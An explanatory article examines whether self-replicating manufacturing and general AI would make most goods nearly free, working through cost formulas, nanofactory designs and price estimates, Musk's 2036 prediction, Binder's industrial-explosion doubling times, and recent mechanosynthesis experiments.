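# Post-scarcity economics: whether advanced replication and general AI would make most goods and trade obsolete

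## The claim and the economic terms it uses

Post-scarcity is a state in which most goods are so cheap to make that people need not choose between them. Writers have imagined it for about a century, at first as the result of steadily growing wealth. The version futurists and technologists now defend depends on two inventions. One is the self-replicating machine, a machine or set of machines that can build a working copy of itself. The other is general AI, which could do all economically valuable work, including physical work once it has suitable robots. They argue that together these would make most goods nearly free and leave little need for trade or money.

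The argument is a chain of five steps:

1. Machines that copy themselves make productive equipment cheap, until a product costs little more than its energy and raw material, plus whatever labour and design people still supply.
2. General AI takes over that labour and design.
3. Prices follow costs down.
4. At those prices people can have the goods they want.
5. People who have what they want have little reason to trade, and so little use for money.

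The price of a chair illustrates why some people find this persuasive. The furniture maker pays carpenters, a designer, a power company, a sawmill and the firm that built the lathe, and these suppliers pay their own workers and suppliers in turn. Every payment eventually goes to someone who worked, owned a natural resource such as the forest, or took a profit. Ordinary automation removes some labour from only one stage of production. Self-replicating machines directed by general AI would remove labour from every stage at once, including mining, power generation and the making of more machines. Competition would then reduce profits, leaving the charge for land, ore and energy, which believers in abundance expect to be small.

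The two inventions depend on each other. A factory that can copy itself still needs people to design its products and repair its faults, while AI with no machinery can do only the work that people do at a desk or on the phone.

The steps can also fail separately. Production could become very cheap without prices following, perhaps because one firm owns the designs. Prices for furniture and clothes might fall almost to nothing while people still traded houses by the sea.

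### Scarcity and cost

Economists call a resource scarce when using it for one purpose means giving up another use of it. This is much broader than the everyday meaning, a shortage. A back garden is scarce in this sense even in a country full of gardens, because the ground under a shed cannot also grow beans.

Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative given up, so something can have a cost without having a price. A family that keeps its spare bedroom as a study pays nobody for the room, but it gives up the rent that a lodger would have paid.

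Two further terms describe how costs change with the number of units made. A fixed cost is a cost that the producer pays once, however many units follow. Marginal cost is the cost of making one more unit. Suppose that a publisher spends $20,000 on writing, testing and laying out a cookbook, and then $3 on the paper, printing and binding of each copy. The $20,000 is the fixed cost and the $3 is the marginal cost. If *F* is the fixed cost, *c* the marginal cost and *n* the number of copies, then

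average cost per copy = *F*/*n* + *c*

Each copy of the cookbook costs $23 in a run of 1,000 and $3.20 in a run of 100,000. The Foresight Institute, an organisation that promotes nanotechnology, makes the same distinction between costs per kind of product, such as design, licensing and regulatory approval, and costs per unit, such as labour, energy, materials and waste disposal. Self-replicating machines would mainly affect the $3 cost per copy. General AI would also affect the one-time cost of $20,000, since it would do the writing and testing.

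A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others. A sandwich is rival, but its recipe is non-rival because a million cooks can follow it at the same time. Recipes, songs and software already cost almost nothing to copy. The hope is that self-replicating machines would make physical goods similarly cheap to copy. A chair would still be rival, since it seats one person at a time, but anyone with the design, the machine and some raw material could make another.

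Finally, a free good is one so plentiful that some is left over after everybody has taken as much as they want at a price of zero. Outdoor air is the usual example. Air in a diver's tank is not a free good, because somebody had to compress it. A free school lunch is not one either, because taxpayers pay for it.

### What "post-scarcity" can mean

Much of the disagreement about post-scarcity comes from using the word for quite different states of affairs.

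It can mean a zero price, where the user pays nothing. As the school lunch shows, a zero price is little evidence of what a good costs to provide, because the good may be plentiful or someone else may be paying for it.

Post-scarcity can also mean a price too low to notice. A household in a rich city pays for its tap water, but nobody there thinks about the bill before drinking a glass. Whether people notice a price depends on how much they buy and on their income. The same household would think about the bill before filling a swimming pool, and a one-dollar meal is a trifle to a surgeon but a serious expense to a family living on three dollars a day. Post-scarcity in this sense therefore requires people to have money to spend, as well as cheap production.

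In its most extreme sense, post-scarcity means that having one thing never rules out having another. No technology could bring this about. Someone who spends an evening at a concert cannot spend it elsewhere, and a plot on a headland that holds one house cannot also hold another. Self-replicating machines would have the same limit, because a machine cannot copy itself during the hours it spends building chairs, so making more chairs today would leave fewer machines tomorrow.

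Critics of the abundance argument are therefore right that people will always have to choose, but this is a weak objection, because goods can become too cheap to think about even while time and headlands remain scarce. The objection has some force against the argument's last step, since whatever stays scarce may still be worth trading. But that step claims only that people would have *little* use for trade and money, which allows for some exceptions. The main dispute is over how many goods could reach a price of zero, or one too low to notice, and for whom.

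### From Keynes to the replicator

The early form of the idea relied on ordinary economic growth rather than a remarkable machine. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, written during the Depression, John Maynard Keynes (1930) predicted that the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high a century later, which takes growth of only 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. He relied on compound interest and on technical efficiency, which he thought was improving by more than 1 per cent a year. He concluded that, without important wars or an important increase in population, humanity might solve "the economic problem" (the struggle for subsistence), or come within sight of solving it, within a hundred years. He assumed that people's absolute needs can be satisfied, unlike their wish to outdo their neighbours. He imagined a fifteen-hour working week, kept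 up largely because people would be unhappy with nothing to do.

In *Post-Scarcity Anarchism*, the American anarchist Murray Bookchin (1971) wrote that humanity stood "on the threshold of a post-scarcity society". He thought the productive capacity already existed, partly because people had devised machines that automatically make machines, but that capitalism and hierarchy kept society from crossing the threshold. He also thought that equating post-scarcity with a large quantity of goods was as absurd as equating a living organism with a large quantity of chemicals; the word had to cover the freedom and security that abundance makes possible. His ideal society would have no private property and no buying or selling. He saw this as something for a revolution to achieve, whereas the modern argument expects trade to fade because goods have become cheap.

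The modern argument centres on a machine that the science writer Nigel Calder described in recognisable form in 1978. The idea came from the nuclear physicist Theodore Taylor, who called it the Santa Claus Machine. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes Calder's account at length. The machine would sit on the Moon or an asteroid and scoop up rock, which large, flimsy mirrors would vaporise with focused sunlight. A giant version of the laboratory mass spectrograph would then give the atoms an electric charge and send them in a beam through a magnetic field, which would separate them into pure elements by bending the paths of light atoms more than heavy ones. The machine could recombine these elements into any compound or alloy, and make parts by vaporising the chosen materials again and letting them settle on moulds. Its possible products ranged from teacups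 to starships and included more Santa Claus Machines.

Taylor did not think such a machine would end commerce. He expected its early products to be materials that sell for a high price per pound on Earth, in markets worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars a year. He also said the machine could make a product only if somebody knew how to make it and could give the machine the instructions. The machine would therefore not reduce the cost of design, which the current version of the argument relies on general AI to do.

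K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) applied the idea at the molecular scale, describing self-copying assemblers that would bring the cost of goods close to that of their materials and energy. The book introduced molecular manufacturing, the proposal to build products by mechanically guiding molecules into chosen positions.

Most people probably know the idea from *Star Trek*, whose characters order a cup of tea from a "replicator" and get it instantly. Publishers Weekly's review of *Trekonomics*, Manu Saadia's book on the economy of the series, calls the replicator the key to the fictional Federation's victory over scarcity. The Federation has abolished currency, and its citizens work to better themselves and to gain prestige. Freitas and Merkle class the replicator as a kind of Santa Claus Machine. It makes food, clothing and even other machines, but as far as they know, it never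 makes an exact copy of itself in any episode. The modern argument starts from a machine's ability to copy itself.

### Musk's prediction for 2036

The most prominent current advocate is Elon Musk, who runs the car and robot maker Tesla and the rocket and AI company SpaceX. He takes his picture of the future from another fictional source, Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which superintelligent machines run a society without money. Musk has spoken of a "universal high income" since at least 2023. Hilotin explains in *Elon Musk* (2026) that this differs from a universal basic income, a regular payment that provides a minimum standard of living, because Musk expects machines to produce enough for everyone to live well. At the White House on 29 September 2026, Musk said that robots and superintelligence would give everyone in the world better medical care than he can get now.

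Musk's predictions have become more definite about timing. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted him as guessing that money would stop being relevant "if you go out long enough" and if AI and robotics kept improving. In January 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Musk Predicts AI Will Lead to Abundance When AGI Arrives*, he told people not to worry about saving for a retirement 10 or 20 years away. In June, SpaceX's flotation took his net worth past $1.1 trillion. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk replied "Yeah, pretty much" when the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis asked him whether money was losing its value just as he became so rich.

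Musk gave a firm date in July 2026, in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026). Zanny Minton Beddoes, the magazine's editor-in-chief, asked how his companies would make money in ten years. "Money won't matter in 2036," he answered. She doubted that his shareholders agreed. He conceded that people would need money "between now and then", and that a pandemic or a world war could upset the forecast. The Economist's accompanying article, *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, remarked that his optimism conveniently serves his interests. The investor Vinod Khosla accepted the prediction with a condition similar to Bookchin's. He wrote that money would cease to matter "only if the politics permits this great abundance", as Lichtenberg reported in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* (2026).

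Musk defined an economy as the production of goods and the provision of services. He argued that AI supplies the intelligence and humanoid robots let it act on physical things, so vast numbers of intelligent robots amount to a "quasi-infinite economy". People want money for food, housing, transport and entertainment, he said, and he asked what they would need it for if machines provided more of these than anyone could possibly consume. His argument depends almost entirely on that condition, and he agreed with Minton Beddoes that humanoid robots cannot yet do the physical jobs involved.

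When she asked what people without jobs would live on, Musk proposed that the treasury simply issue cheques. She objected that this would cause inflation. He replied that inflation depends on the ratio of money to goods and services, so that if output grows faster than the money supply, prices fall. Economists write the relation as

*P* = *MV*/*Q*

where *P* is the average price level, *M* the quantity of money, *V* the number of times a year that each unit of money changes hands, and *Q* the output of goods and services. Musk left out *V*, which does no harm if *V* stays steady. He supposed that output might rise by a thousand per cent, which is to say elevenfold. If the treasury increased the quantity of money fivefold over the same period, prices would fall to five-elevenths of their old level, or about 45 per cent.

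The arithmetic resolves the worry about inflation, but falling prices are not in themselves a sign of abundance. A government could halve the average price level today by halving the quantity of money, without giving anyone more goods. Abundance has to come from higher output, *Q*, and so from the machines. The cheques are also money, which people would spend at posted prices. Musk described to Minton Beddoes an economy whose prices have become too low to notice, a much weaker claim than his podcast remark the previous November that "money disappears as a concept".

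## How self-replicating manufacturing would lower the cost of goods

Part of the price of a chair pays for the lathe used to make it, including the workers and machines that made the lathe. If a machine can build copies of itself unattended, each copy costs only its materials and energy, plus some wear on the machine that built it.

Some simple algebra gives the size of the effect. Let *m* be the cost of the material and energy in a kilogram of output, and suppose that each kilogram of machine makes *L* kilograms of output before it wears out. If that output can include new machines, the cost *k* of a kilogram of machine is

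*k* = *m* + *k*/*L*, which gives *k* = *mL*/(*L* − 1)

The term *k*/*L*, the wear on the parent machine, is also the equipment cost per kilogram of ordinary product. If *m* is $1 and a machine makes 4,400 times its own weight before wearing out, a kilogram of new machine costs barely more than $1, and the equipment adds about 0.02 cents to each kilogram of goods. If the machine makes only twice its own weight, at the same *m*, a kilogram of machine costs $2 and the equipment adds $1 to each kilogram of goods. Copying therefore does little to lower the price of goods unless each machine lasts long enough to make many times its own weight. The formula also leaves out time, which matters a great deal when copying is slow.

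### The comparison with farming

*It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* (MIT Technology Review, 1997) notes that a potato contains tens of thousands of genes and proteins and a great deal of molecular machinery, yet cost less than a dollar a pound at the time. Potatoes were this cheap because a potato with soil, water, air and sunlight makes more potatoes. Freitas and Merkle, using wood and wheat as examples, expect self-replication to bring the cost per pound of most manufactured products down to the same level or lower.

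The comparison with potatoes shows that intricate things can be cheap when they come from machinery that copies itself. But potatoes are not free, since the farmer still pays for land, fertiliser and harvesting, and a potato plant can make only potatoes. The products of living things also vary widely in price. Freitas and Merkle use them to estimate the eventual cost of a molecular computer memory, and get a range of $1 to $1,000 a kilogram.

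The case that machines could copy themselves comes mainly from Drexler. *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2006), an expanded edition of his 1986 book, argued that living cells prove self-replication possible, as birds prove flight possible. It described two ways of achieving it. One is to automate ordinary industry fully, so that robots would assemble robots, make the parts, and run the mines and generators. A Fujitsu Fanuc plant of the 1980s was already partly automated in this way. Its machining section ran day and night, with nineteen workers during the day shift and none at night, and the factory made 250 machines a month, 100 of them robots. Drexler called a fully automatic network of such factories a "clanking replicator".

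A clanking replicator has to make every kind of part it contains. Drexler thought the equipment for making computer chips would by itself be too bulky for a compact machine, although a replicator could use chips supplied from outside, much as a rabbit gets its vitamins from food. His other route, molecular manufacturing, avoids this problem because its parts are atoms, which don't have to be made.

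In 1986, Drexler imagined growing a rocket engine in a vat. Assemblers smaller than bacteria would link up into a scaffold in the shape of the engine, build it in diamond and sapphire from chemicals in the surrounding fluid, and then float away, in less than a day. He later decided that free-floating replicators were needlessly complex and inefficient, and proposed a desktop factory instead.

*Unbounding the Future*, a 1991 book by Drexler, Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, estimates the costs of such a factory. Energy would cost about a dollar per kilogram of product, since making something should take roughly the energy released by burning the same weight of wood or coal. Raw materials such as methanol and ammonia cost tens of cents a kilogram. Equipment that costs a few dollars a kilogram and makes thousands of kilograms of goods adds very little to the cost of each kilogram, and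 a plant that needs hardly any workers can be built wherever land is cheap. The book concludes that the products could be "as inexpensive as potatoes".

### From feedstock to finished product

Nanofactories exist only as designs, which usually use a simple hydrocarbon such as natural gas, propane or acetylene as the raw material. The design in Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* also uses small amounts of other molecules to supply elements such as oxygen, nitrogen and silicon. A nanofactory would also need electricity and cooling.

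Freitas and Merkle describe the desktop factory that Drexler designed in 1992. Sorting devices at the intake pick the needed molecules out of the feedstock and orient them. The molecules then go to tools that perform mechanosynthesis, which forms or breaks chemical bonds by mechanically positioning the reacting molecules.

The MIT Technology Review article explains how such tools might build diamond, whose surface is normally coated with hydrogen atoms that keep it inert. One tool removes two neighbouring hydrogen atoms, leaving two reactive spots. Another presses a pair of carbon atoms against those spots, and the pair stays bonded because the reaction releases far more energy than heat could supply to undo it. The tool then withdraws and picks up another pair. The arm holding the tool has to be very stiff because heat makes everything at this scale shake, which is one reason to build the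 machinery itself out of diamond.

Drexler's factory uses two kinds of machinery. Mills, which are conveyor belts lined with fixed tools that each repeat a single operation, make standard blocks up to a thousandth of a millimetre across. Programmable arms then put the blocks together. Assembly continues in stages, each using larger and slower machines to join the pieces from the stage before. There are ten stages in all. The finished product weighs about a kilogram, measures about 20 centimetres and takes about an hour to make. Since the factory also weighs about a kilogram, it could copy itself in about an hour, provided it can make all of its own parts.

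Phoenix (2003) pointed out in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* that each station in a mill does only one chemical operation, so a set of mills that could make every part of a nanofactory might be very big, and nobody had worked out how big. Phoenix's design instead uses an enormous number of identical fabricators, each of which builds a cube about its own size, 200 nanometres (0.0002 millimetres) wide. Machinery joins eight cubes into one twice as wide, then repeats the process with the larger cubes. After eighteen rounds, the blocks are 5 centimetres across. A factory about a metre wide would produce eight such blocks in a cycle lasting some hours, and a product could then unfold into something bigger than the factory.

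Phoenix thought nearly all of this was within reach of present-day engineering. The important exception was the fabricator, which he assumed someone else would supply. According to MIT Technology Review, the fabricator's tools would have to make no more than one mistake in a billion operations, whereas chemists consider one in a hundred a good error rate for a reaction.

### Counting the doublings

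A single molecular tool is too slow to make anything large enough for a person to hold. Phoenix calculated that one fabricator placing a million atoms a second would take more than a billion years to build a gram. A short calculation gives the number of tools needed to make a kilogram of diamond in a reasonable time.

A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms, or 2.5 × 10^25 of the two-atom units that the tool places. A tool that performs a million operations a second places 10^10 units in 10,000 seconds, which is a little under three hours. So

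number of tools = (2.5 × 10^25) / 10^10 = 2.5 × 10^15

No conventional factory could make 2.5 quadrillion molecular arms one at a time, but doubling from a single tool would take about 51 rounds, because 2^51 is about 2.3 quadrillion. At ten million atoms each, a figure that Freitas and Merkle take from earlier designs, the arms would together weigh about half a gram. The rest of the factory would be frame, conveyors, power supply and cooling.

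With a doubling time of 1,000 seconds, a stock of self-replicating machines doubles 51 times in about 14 hours. If the stock doubles once a day, this takes about seven weeks, and if it doubles once a year, about half a century.

Drexler imagined a replicator of a billion atoms, a number that includes a wide margin for error. Placing a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as long as bacteria take in good conditions. The original alone would make 36 copies in ten hours, but if every copy also copied itself, there would be more than 68 billion replicators by then. Drexler added that they would outweigh the Earth in under two days if they didn't run out of chemicals long before.

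The speed of the tools matters much more than their number. If each tool performed one operation a second instead of a million, making a kilogram in three hours would take a million times as many tools. This adds only 20 doublings, but each doubling would also take a million times as long. Drexler's replicator would need about 32 years to copy itself, and the 71 doublings would take more than 2,000 years.

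Designers can also trade speed against flexibility. Freitas and Merkle compared two imaginary factories, each of which starts from a seed of 500 billion atoms and grows until it can lay down about half a cubic millimetre of diamond a second. The factory made of specialised mills reaches that rate after 28 doublings, which take 28 seconds. The factory made of general-purpose arms needs 32 doublings and 1,276 seconds, but can build far more kinds of thing. These times are best used to compare the two designs, because they depend heavily on the speeds Freitas and Merkle assumed and leave out the limits that power and waste heat would impose.

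### What a kilogram might cost

The most detailed estimate of the price of nanofactory goods comes from *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory* (Freitas, 2006). Freitas imagined that after a 20-year introduction, nearly every household in a rich country would own a machine that weighs 10 kilograms and makes a kilogram of goods an hour. It would run half the time for ten years, producing about 44,000 kilograms, or 4,400 times its own weight. He estimated that the goods would cost about $1 a kilogram, in the dollars of the time.

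| Item | Basis of the figure | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| The machine | $4,400 spread over 44,000 kg | $0.10 |
| Feedstock | an optimistic price for gas piped to the home | $0.70 |
| Fees, taxes, financing and rights | a rough allowance | $0.20 |
| Total | | $1.00 |

Freitas thought a manufacturer might reasonably charge $4,400, about the price at the time of a good large television or a top laptop. The feedstock figure is lower than the $0.90 a kilogram that American households then paid for propane, and it leaves out the costlier gases that would supply other elements. The $0.20 covers many small charges, including $0.05 a kilogram for interest on the purchase price at 5 per cent and about $0.03 for registration fees like those California charges for cars. A 10 per cent royalty, typical for written works, would add another $0.10.

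Freitas compared his estimate of $1 per kilogram with shop prices. Bread and meat cost $3 to $5 a kilogram, a good pair of shoes about $100 and a good laptop about $1,000. By this comparison, food would become a few times cheaper, shoes a hundred times and laptops a thousand times. Food prices would fall less because crops and livestock already reproduce themselves. Allowing for slow and incomplete change, he expected average prices to fall about fivefold over two decades for non-durable goods such as food and about a hundredfold for durable goods.

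One machine would be enough for a family. He estimates that four people use about 1,600 kilograms of food and other non-durables a year, which leaves 2,800 kilograms of capacity for everything else. That would be enough to make 14 cars a year if diamond-like materials cut a car's weight from 2,000 kilograms to 200.

The reduction in weight matters as much as the price per kilogram. At Freitas's rate, the output used in such a car would cost $200, compared with $2,000 for a car of ordinary weight. Drexler's claim in his 2006 preface that a nanofactory could make a powerful laptop for about a dime also depends on low weight. At his estimate of a dollar per kilogram for raw materials, the laptop would have to weigh about 100 grams.

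Two of Freitas's assumptions look generous. He means the $0.70 to cover both energy and material, but he bases it on the price of gas alone. Adding the energy cost given in *Unbounding the Future*, a dollar a kilogram, would double his total to $2. That would scarcely affect the comparison with laptops, but it would remove much of the advantage over bread. He also assumes that the household machine can make food. The Nanofactory Collaboration, in which Freitas is a leading figure, expects the first nanofactories to make diamond-like products. It leaves the softer molecules found in living things to later machines, which might need a different design.

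Freitas also calculated the cost with cheaper energy, assuming that the price of acetylene could fall in line with the price of electricity. If electricity fell from its usual 10 cents a kilowatt-hour to 1 cent, the total would be about $0.49 a kilogram, and at 0.1 cents it would be about $0.32. If energy and materials were free, the machine and the fees would still cost $0.30 a kilogram, which he called an irreducible minimum.

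Freitas's price floor is irreducible only if people cannot copy the machine. Freitas said that a 10-kilogram machine would cost about $10 to make, at $1 a kilogram. The other $4,390 of its price goes on sales staff, advertising, lawyers, insurance and profit. A household that could make its own machine for $10 would pay about 0.02 cents of equipment cost per kilogram of goods instead of 10 cents, which matches the formula's result. Freitas assumed that manufacturers would prevent this, because a firm can hardly make money from a machine that its customers can copy. The remaining 20 cents consists of taxes, fees, interest and royalties, which depend on law and finance rather than chemistry. His floor is therefore a forecast that sellers and governments would keep prices well above the cost of production.

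The price of aluminium shows how technology can set a floor on the cost of a good. According to Freitas, the metal cost $16 a pound in 1884, when people used it for fine tableware. A cheap electrical process followed in 1886, and by 1914 the price had fallen nearly a hundredfold, to 19 cents. By then it had reached a floor that depended on the cost of electricity.

### The energy bill of an early design

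The estimates of a dollar or so a kilogram are for mature technology, and an early machine could cost far more to run. Freitas and Merkle calculated that a microscopic assembler they had designed, powered by sound waves, would use 3.8 × 10^12 joules per kilogram of product. That is about a million kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $100,000 at 10 cents each. A factory that made a kilogram an hour this way would draw about a gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor.

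Almost all of that energy would be wasted. Freitas and Merkle assumed that a process at the theoretical minimum loses one bond's worth of energy for every chemical bond it forms, and by that standard their assembler is about 0.001 per cent efficient. The minimum is roughly 60 million joules per kilogram, which would cost $1.70 at the same price of electricity. The estimate in *Unbounding the Future* is therefore reasonable for a process that wastes very little energy, but the early design would use about 60,000 times the minimum.

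The largest saving would probably come from faster copying. The assembler takes nearly twelve days to copy itself and draws power the whole time. Freitas and Merkle think it would have to copy itself at least a thousand times faster to match a living thing of the same size. If it did so on the same power, the energy cost would fall to about $100 a kilogram. To reach $2, designers would also have to cut the energy the assembler uses for each operation about fiftyfold. Cheaper electricity would help, but its price is unlikely to fall enough to make up for the machine's inefficiency.

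The early design could still be profitable for some products, even at $100,000 a kilogram. Freitas and Merkle note that the working surface of a computer chip costs nearly $7 million a kilogram and gem-quality diamond $28 million. But the process would be limited to luxuries and specialised components, because it would be too expensive for ordinary goods such as chairs.

### Robots that build robots

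Most of the recent argument returns to the clanking replicator, a large machine that copies itself, rather than relying on molecular machines. Freitas and Merkle doubted in 2004 that such large replicators would make commercial sense. They plotted copying time against weight for 126 species and nine artificial systems, most of them only proposals, and found that the time grows roughly with the fourth root of the weight, so a system sixteen times as heavy takes about twice as long to copy itself. A lunar factory that NASA studied in the early 1980s would have weighed 100 tons and taken a year to copy itself.

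A millionfold expansion takes 20 doublings. If each doubling took between a month and a year, the expansion would take roughly 2 to 20 years. Investors would pay skilled people to operate the machines by remote control throughout that time, and the finished factory would be nearly obsolete. If each doubling took 1,000 seconds, the same expansion would take about five and a half hours.

General AI would remove the objection about operators' wages. The other objection is much weaker if the expansion starts from all existing industry instead of a single seed factory, because a few doublings would then make a large difference.

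Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimated the doubling time for this case, assuming AI that can do all the cognitive work people do, robots for it to control, and no other new technology. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks, if it works as fast as a person and seldom breaks down. But Binder found that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would barely change the growth rate, because they make up only a small part of what the economy has to produce.

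His method relies on input-output tables, in which the American government records what each of about 400 industries buys from all the others. To see how it works, imagine an economy whose only product is machines. Suppose that $100 worth of machines turns out $69 worth of new ones a year, after replacing everything that has worn out or gone into production. If the owners put all the new machines straight to work, the stock grows at a rate *g* of 0.69 a year, and

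doubling time = ln 2 / *g* ≈ 0.69 / 0.69 = 1 year

With 400 industries the calculation is harder, because steelworks need electricity and power stations need steel. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the fastest rate at which all the industries can grow together. Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, defines this rate as the economy's growth rate when it reinvests all its output. Any industry whose equipment takes a long time to produce enough to replace itself limits how fast the whole economy can grow.

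| Case | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| American production methods of 2017, all output reinvested | about 1 year |
| The same, allowing for the time construction takes | well under 2 years |
| Half of output reinvested, half left for people to use | 20 months |
| Production methods adapted to cheap robot labour | 4 to 8 months |

The last estimate comes from a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which assumes firms can switch to cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and to methods that use more labour, since robots would supply the labour. Binder describes that part as a grab bag of effects with their own uncertainties, so the one-year figure is firmer. Even that figure is a maximum for an economy that is already fully automated. The series it comes from falls between the views of most economists, who expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth, and those of people closer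 to AI development, such as Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, whose 2025 work on an industrial explosion describes far more radical change.

The process could continue even if automation were incomplete. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers from the other nineteen could move to that one, and production could grow twentyfold before running short of workers. This argument is reasonable if most people can learn the remaining work, but weaker if that work needs rare skills. Binder's figures also do not account for raw materials becoming harder to extract as production grows.

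Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and that production was doubling every six months. People still build these robots in ordinary factories, so the growth does not show that self-replication is under way, and six months is not the doubling time of a self-replicating stock. Production can double this quickly because it is so small compared with the industries that supply the parts. Once robot makers needed a large share of the world's motors, chips and electricity, they could grow only as fast as those industries did.

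Binder expects the same constraint to apply in the early years of an industrial explosion. If general AI arrived tomorrow, overall production would take several years to double, and electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. Prices of physical goods would rise at first, because investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers.

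Prices would rise at first because of opportunity cost: a machine making goods could be copying itself instead. While machines are scarce and can double in a year, the buyer of a year's output of chairs has to pay the owner enough to make up for the second machine the owner could have had. The formula at the start of this section leaves this cost out, so it describes prices only after there are enough machines that another one is worth little more than its materials. That point could come within days of the first working machine if the doubling time is an hour, but would take much longer if it is a year or more. Binder calculates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, and thinks this would be possible within about a decade of full automation.

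## How close molecular manufacturing is

Copying times of an hour or less depend on molecular manufacturing, and nobody has built a nanofactory. For about twenty years, the main dispute was over whether mechanosynthesis, the central process in molecular manufacturing, was chemically possible. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 showed that it is, for a handful of reactions on silicon. It is still unclear whether engineers can get from those reactions to a factory, and how long that would take.

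### The Drexler–Smalley dispute

Richard Smalley shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, hollow carbon molecules. He credited Drexler's *Engines of Creation* with starting his own work in nanotechnology, but he came to think the book's central machine was impossible. In his 2001 *Scientific American* article "Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots", he asked how soon the world would see Drexler's tiny robots and answered "never".

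Smalley had two objections. In an ordinary chemical reaction, he wrote, five to 15 atoms move together in a space no more than a nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre) on each side. He thought a machine would need a finger for each atom, and the fingers would not all fit because they are made of atoms too. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. His second objection, the "sticky fingers" problem, was that an atom might stay bonded to the tool when the machine was supposed to release it.

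*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces four letters between the two men. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed machines with fingers to grip individual atoms. His machines would move whole reactive molecules, whose atoms are already held in place by their bonds. They would only have to bring two molecules together in the right position, and would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping other molecules apart. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machinery of living cells, have no fingers either.

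Smalley replied that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, so a machine that used them could not make silicon crystals, steel or most other materials of modern technology. Drexler answered that a nanofactory would use computer-controlled conveyors and positioning devices instead of enzymes. In his last letter, Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". He expected very few reactions to work reliably. Only experiments could test this objection, but it was better than his "fat fingers" argument, which applied to a design nobody had proposed.

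Freitas and Merkle sided with Drexler in 2004, noting that many reactions involve just two reactants, so one can sit on a surface while a single tool carries the other. They also argued that sticky fingers would be a fundamental problem only if no useful set of reactions avoided it, and that ribosomes already assemble proteins without trouble. This is a fair answer to the claim that molecular manufacturing is impossible, but it doesn't show how many reactions would work outside a cell.

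GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a 2015 review by an American charity evaluator, describes two official assessments that left the matter unsettled. Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering dismissed the idea in 2004, largely for Smalley's reasons. In 2006 the US National Academy of Sciences found no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but concluded that nobody could yet predict such a system's speed, error rate or range of reactions. It recommended funding experiments.

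### An upside-down microscope

The most relevant experiments come from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa that hopes to sell atomically precise products. The Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company fund it, and Freitas and Merkle co-authored its papers.

CBN adapted the scanning tunnelling microscope, which normally moves a sharp metal tip just above a surface. A small electric current crosses the gap and changes so steeply with distance that the instrument can map single atoms. Researchers have also used such tips to move atoms for more than three decades. But they seldom know exactly which atoms are at the end of the tip, so it is a poor chemical tool.

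Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, reversed the arrangement. Their moving probe is a silicon pyramid with a flat, clean top, and the building takes place on that top. Facing it is a silicon wafer with a sparse scattering of tall molecules, which act as the sharp tips. Each molecule is a rigid cage on three legs, with two carbon atoms at its head and an iodine atom as a protective cap. The procedure has five steps:

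1. Scan the flat silicon with one of the molecules to get an image of it, and choose a target atom.
2. Raise the voltage until the iodine comes off and exposes the reactive carbon.
3. Line up the carbon with the target and set the voltage to zero, so that no current can drive the reaction.
4. Bring the two surfaces together by a set distance, draw them apart and scan again. If nothing has changed, repeat the approach 0.05 nanometres deeper.
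5. Move to a fresh molecule and use it to inspect the result.

In the first experiment, the team tried to remove a hydrogen atom from the silicon. Hydrogen bonds more strongly to the carbon than to silicon, but at a distance an energy barrier prevents the transfer. According to the team's calculations, the barrier shrinks and then vanishes as the surfaces approach. The reaction therefore needs no heat, and it worked at 4.4 kelvin, a few degrees above absolute zero. The tool removed the intended hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials.

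### Adding carbon and removing silicon

A factory must also add atoms. In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, reported adding carbon atoms to silicon at 4 kelvin. They removed two hydrogen atoms from the silicon to leave two reactive sites, then brought up a tool that held a pair of carbon atoms on a molecular cage. The carbon pair bonded to the silicon, and its bond to the cage broke as the tool withdrew, leaving the pair on the surface.

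The team repeated the process to build two four-carbon chains side by side, eight atoms in all.

| Step | Successes | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Place one carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Add a pair to one of these, making a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair in the same way | 27 of 32 | 84% |

Multiplied together, the four yields give about a 70 per cent chance of completing the pattern without a mistake. The largest structure had 18 carbon atoms, in nine separate pairs arranged in an X, and the longest chain had four atoms.

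The last step had the lowest yield, and the same wrong product appeared there repeatedly. Cowie and colleagues suggest that either the tool or the new chain bonded to the neighbouring finished chain. Either would be a crowding problem, similar to Smalley's worry about space. But with only 32 attempts, the true yield could be anywhere from 68 to 93 per cent, so some of the drop may be chance.

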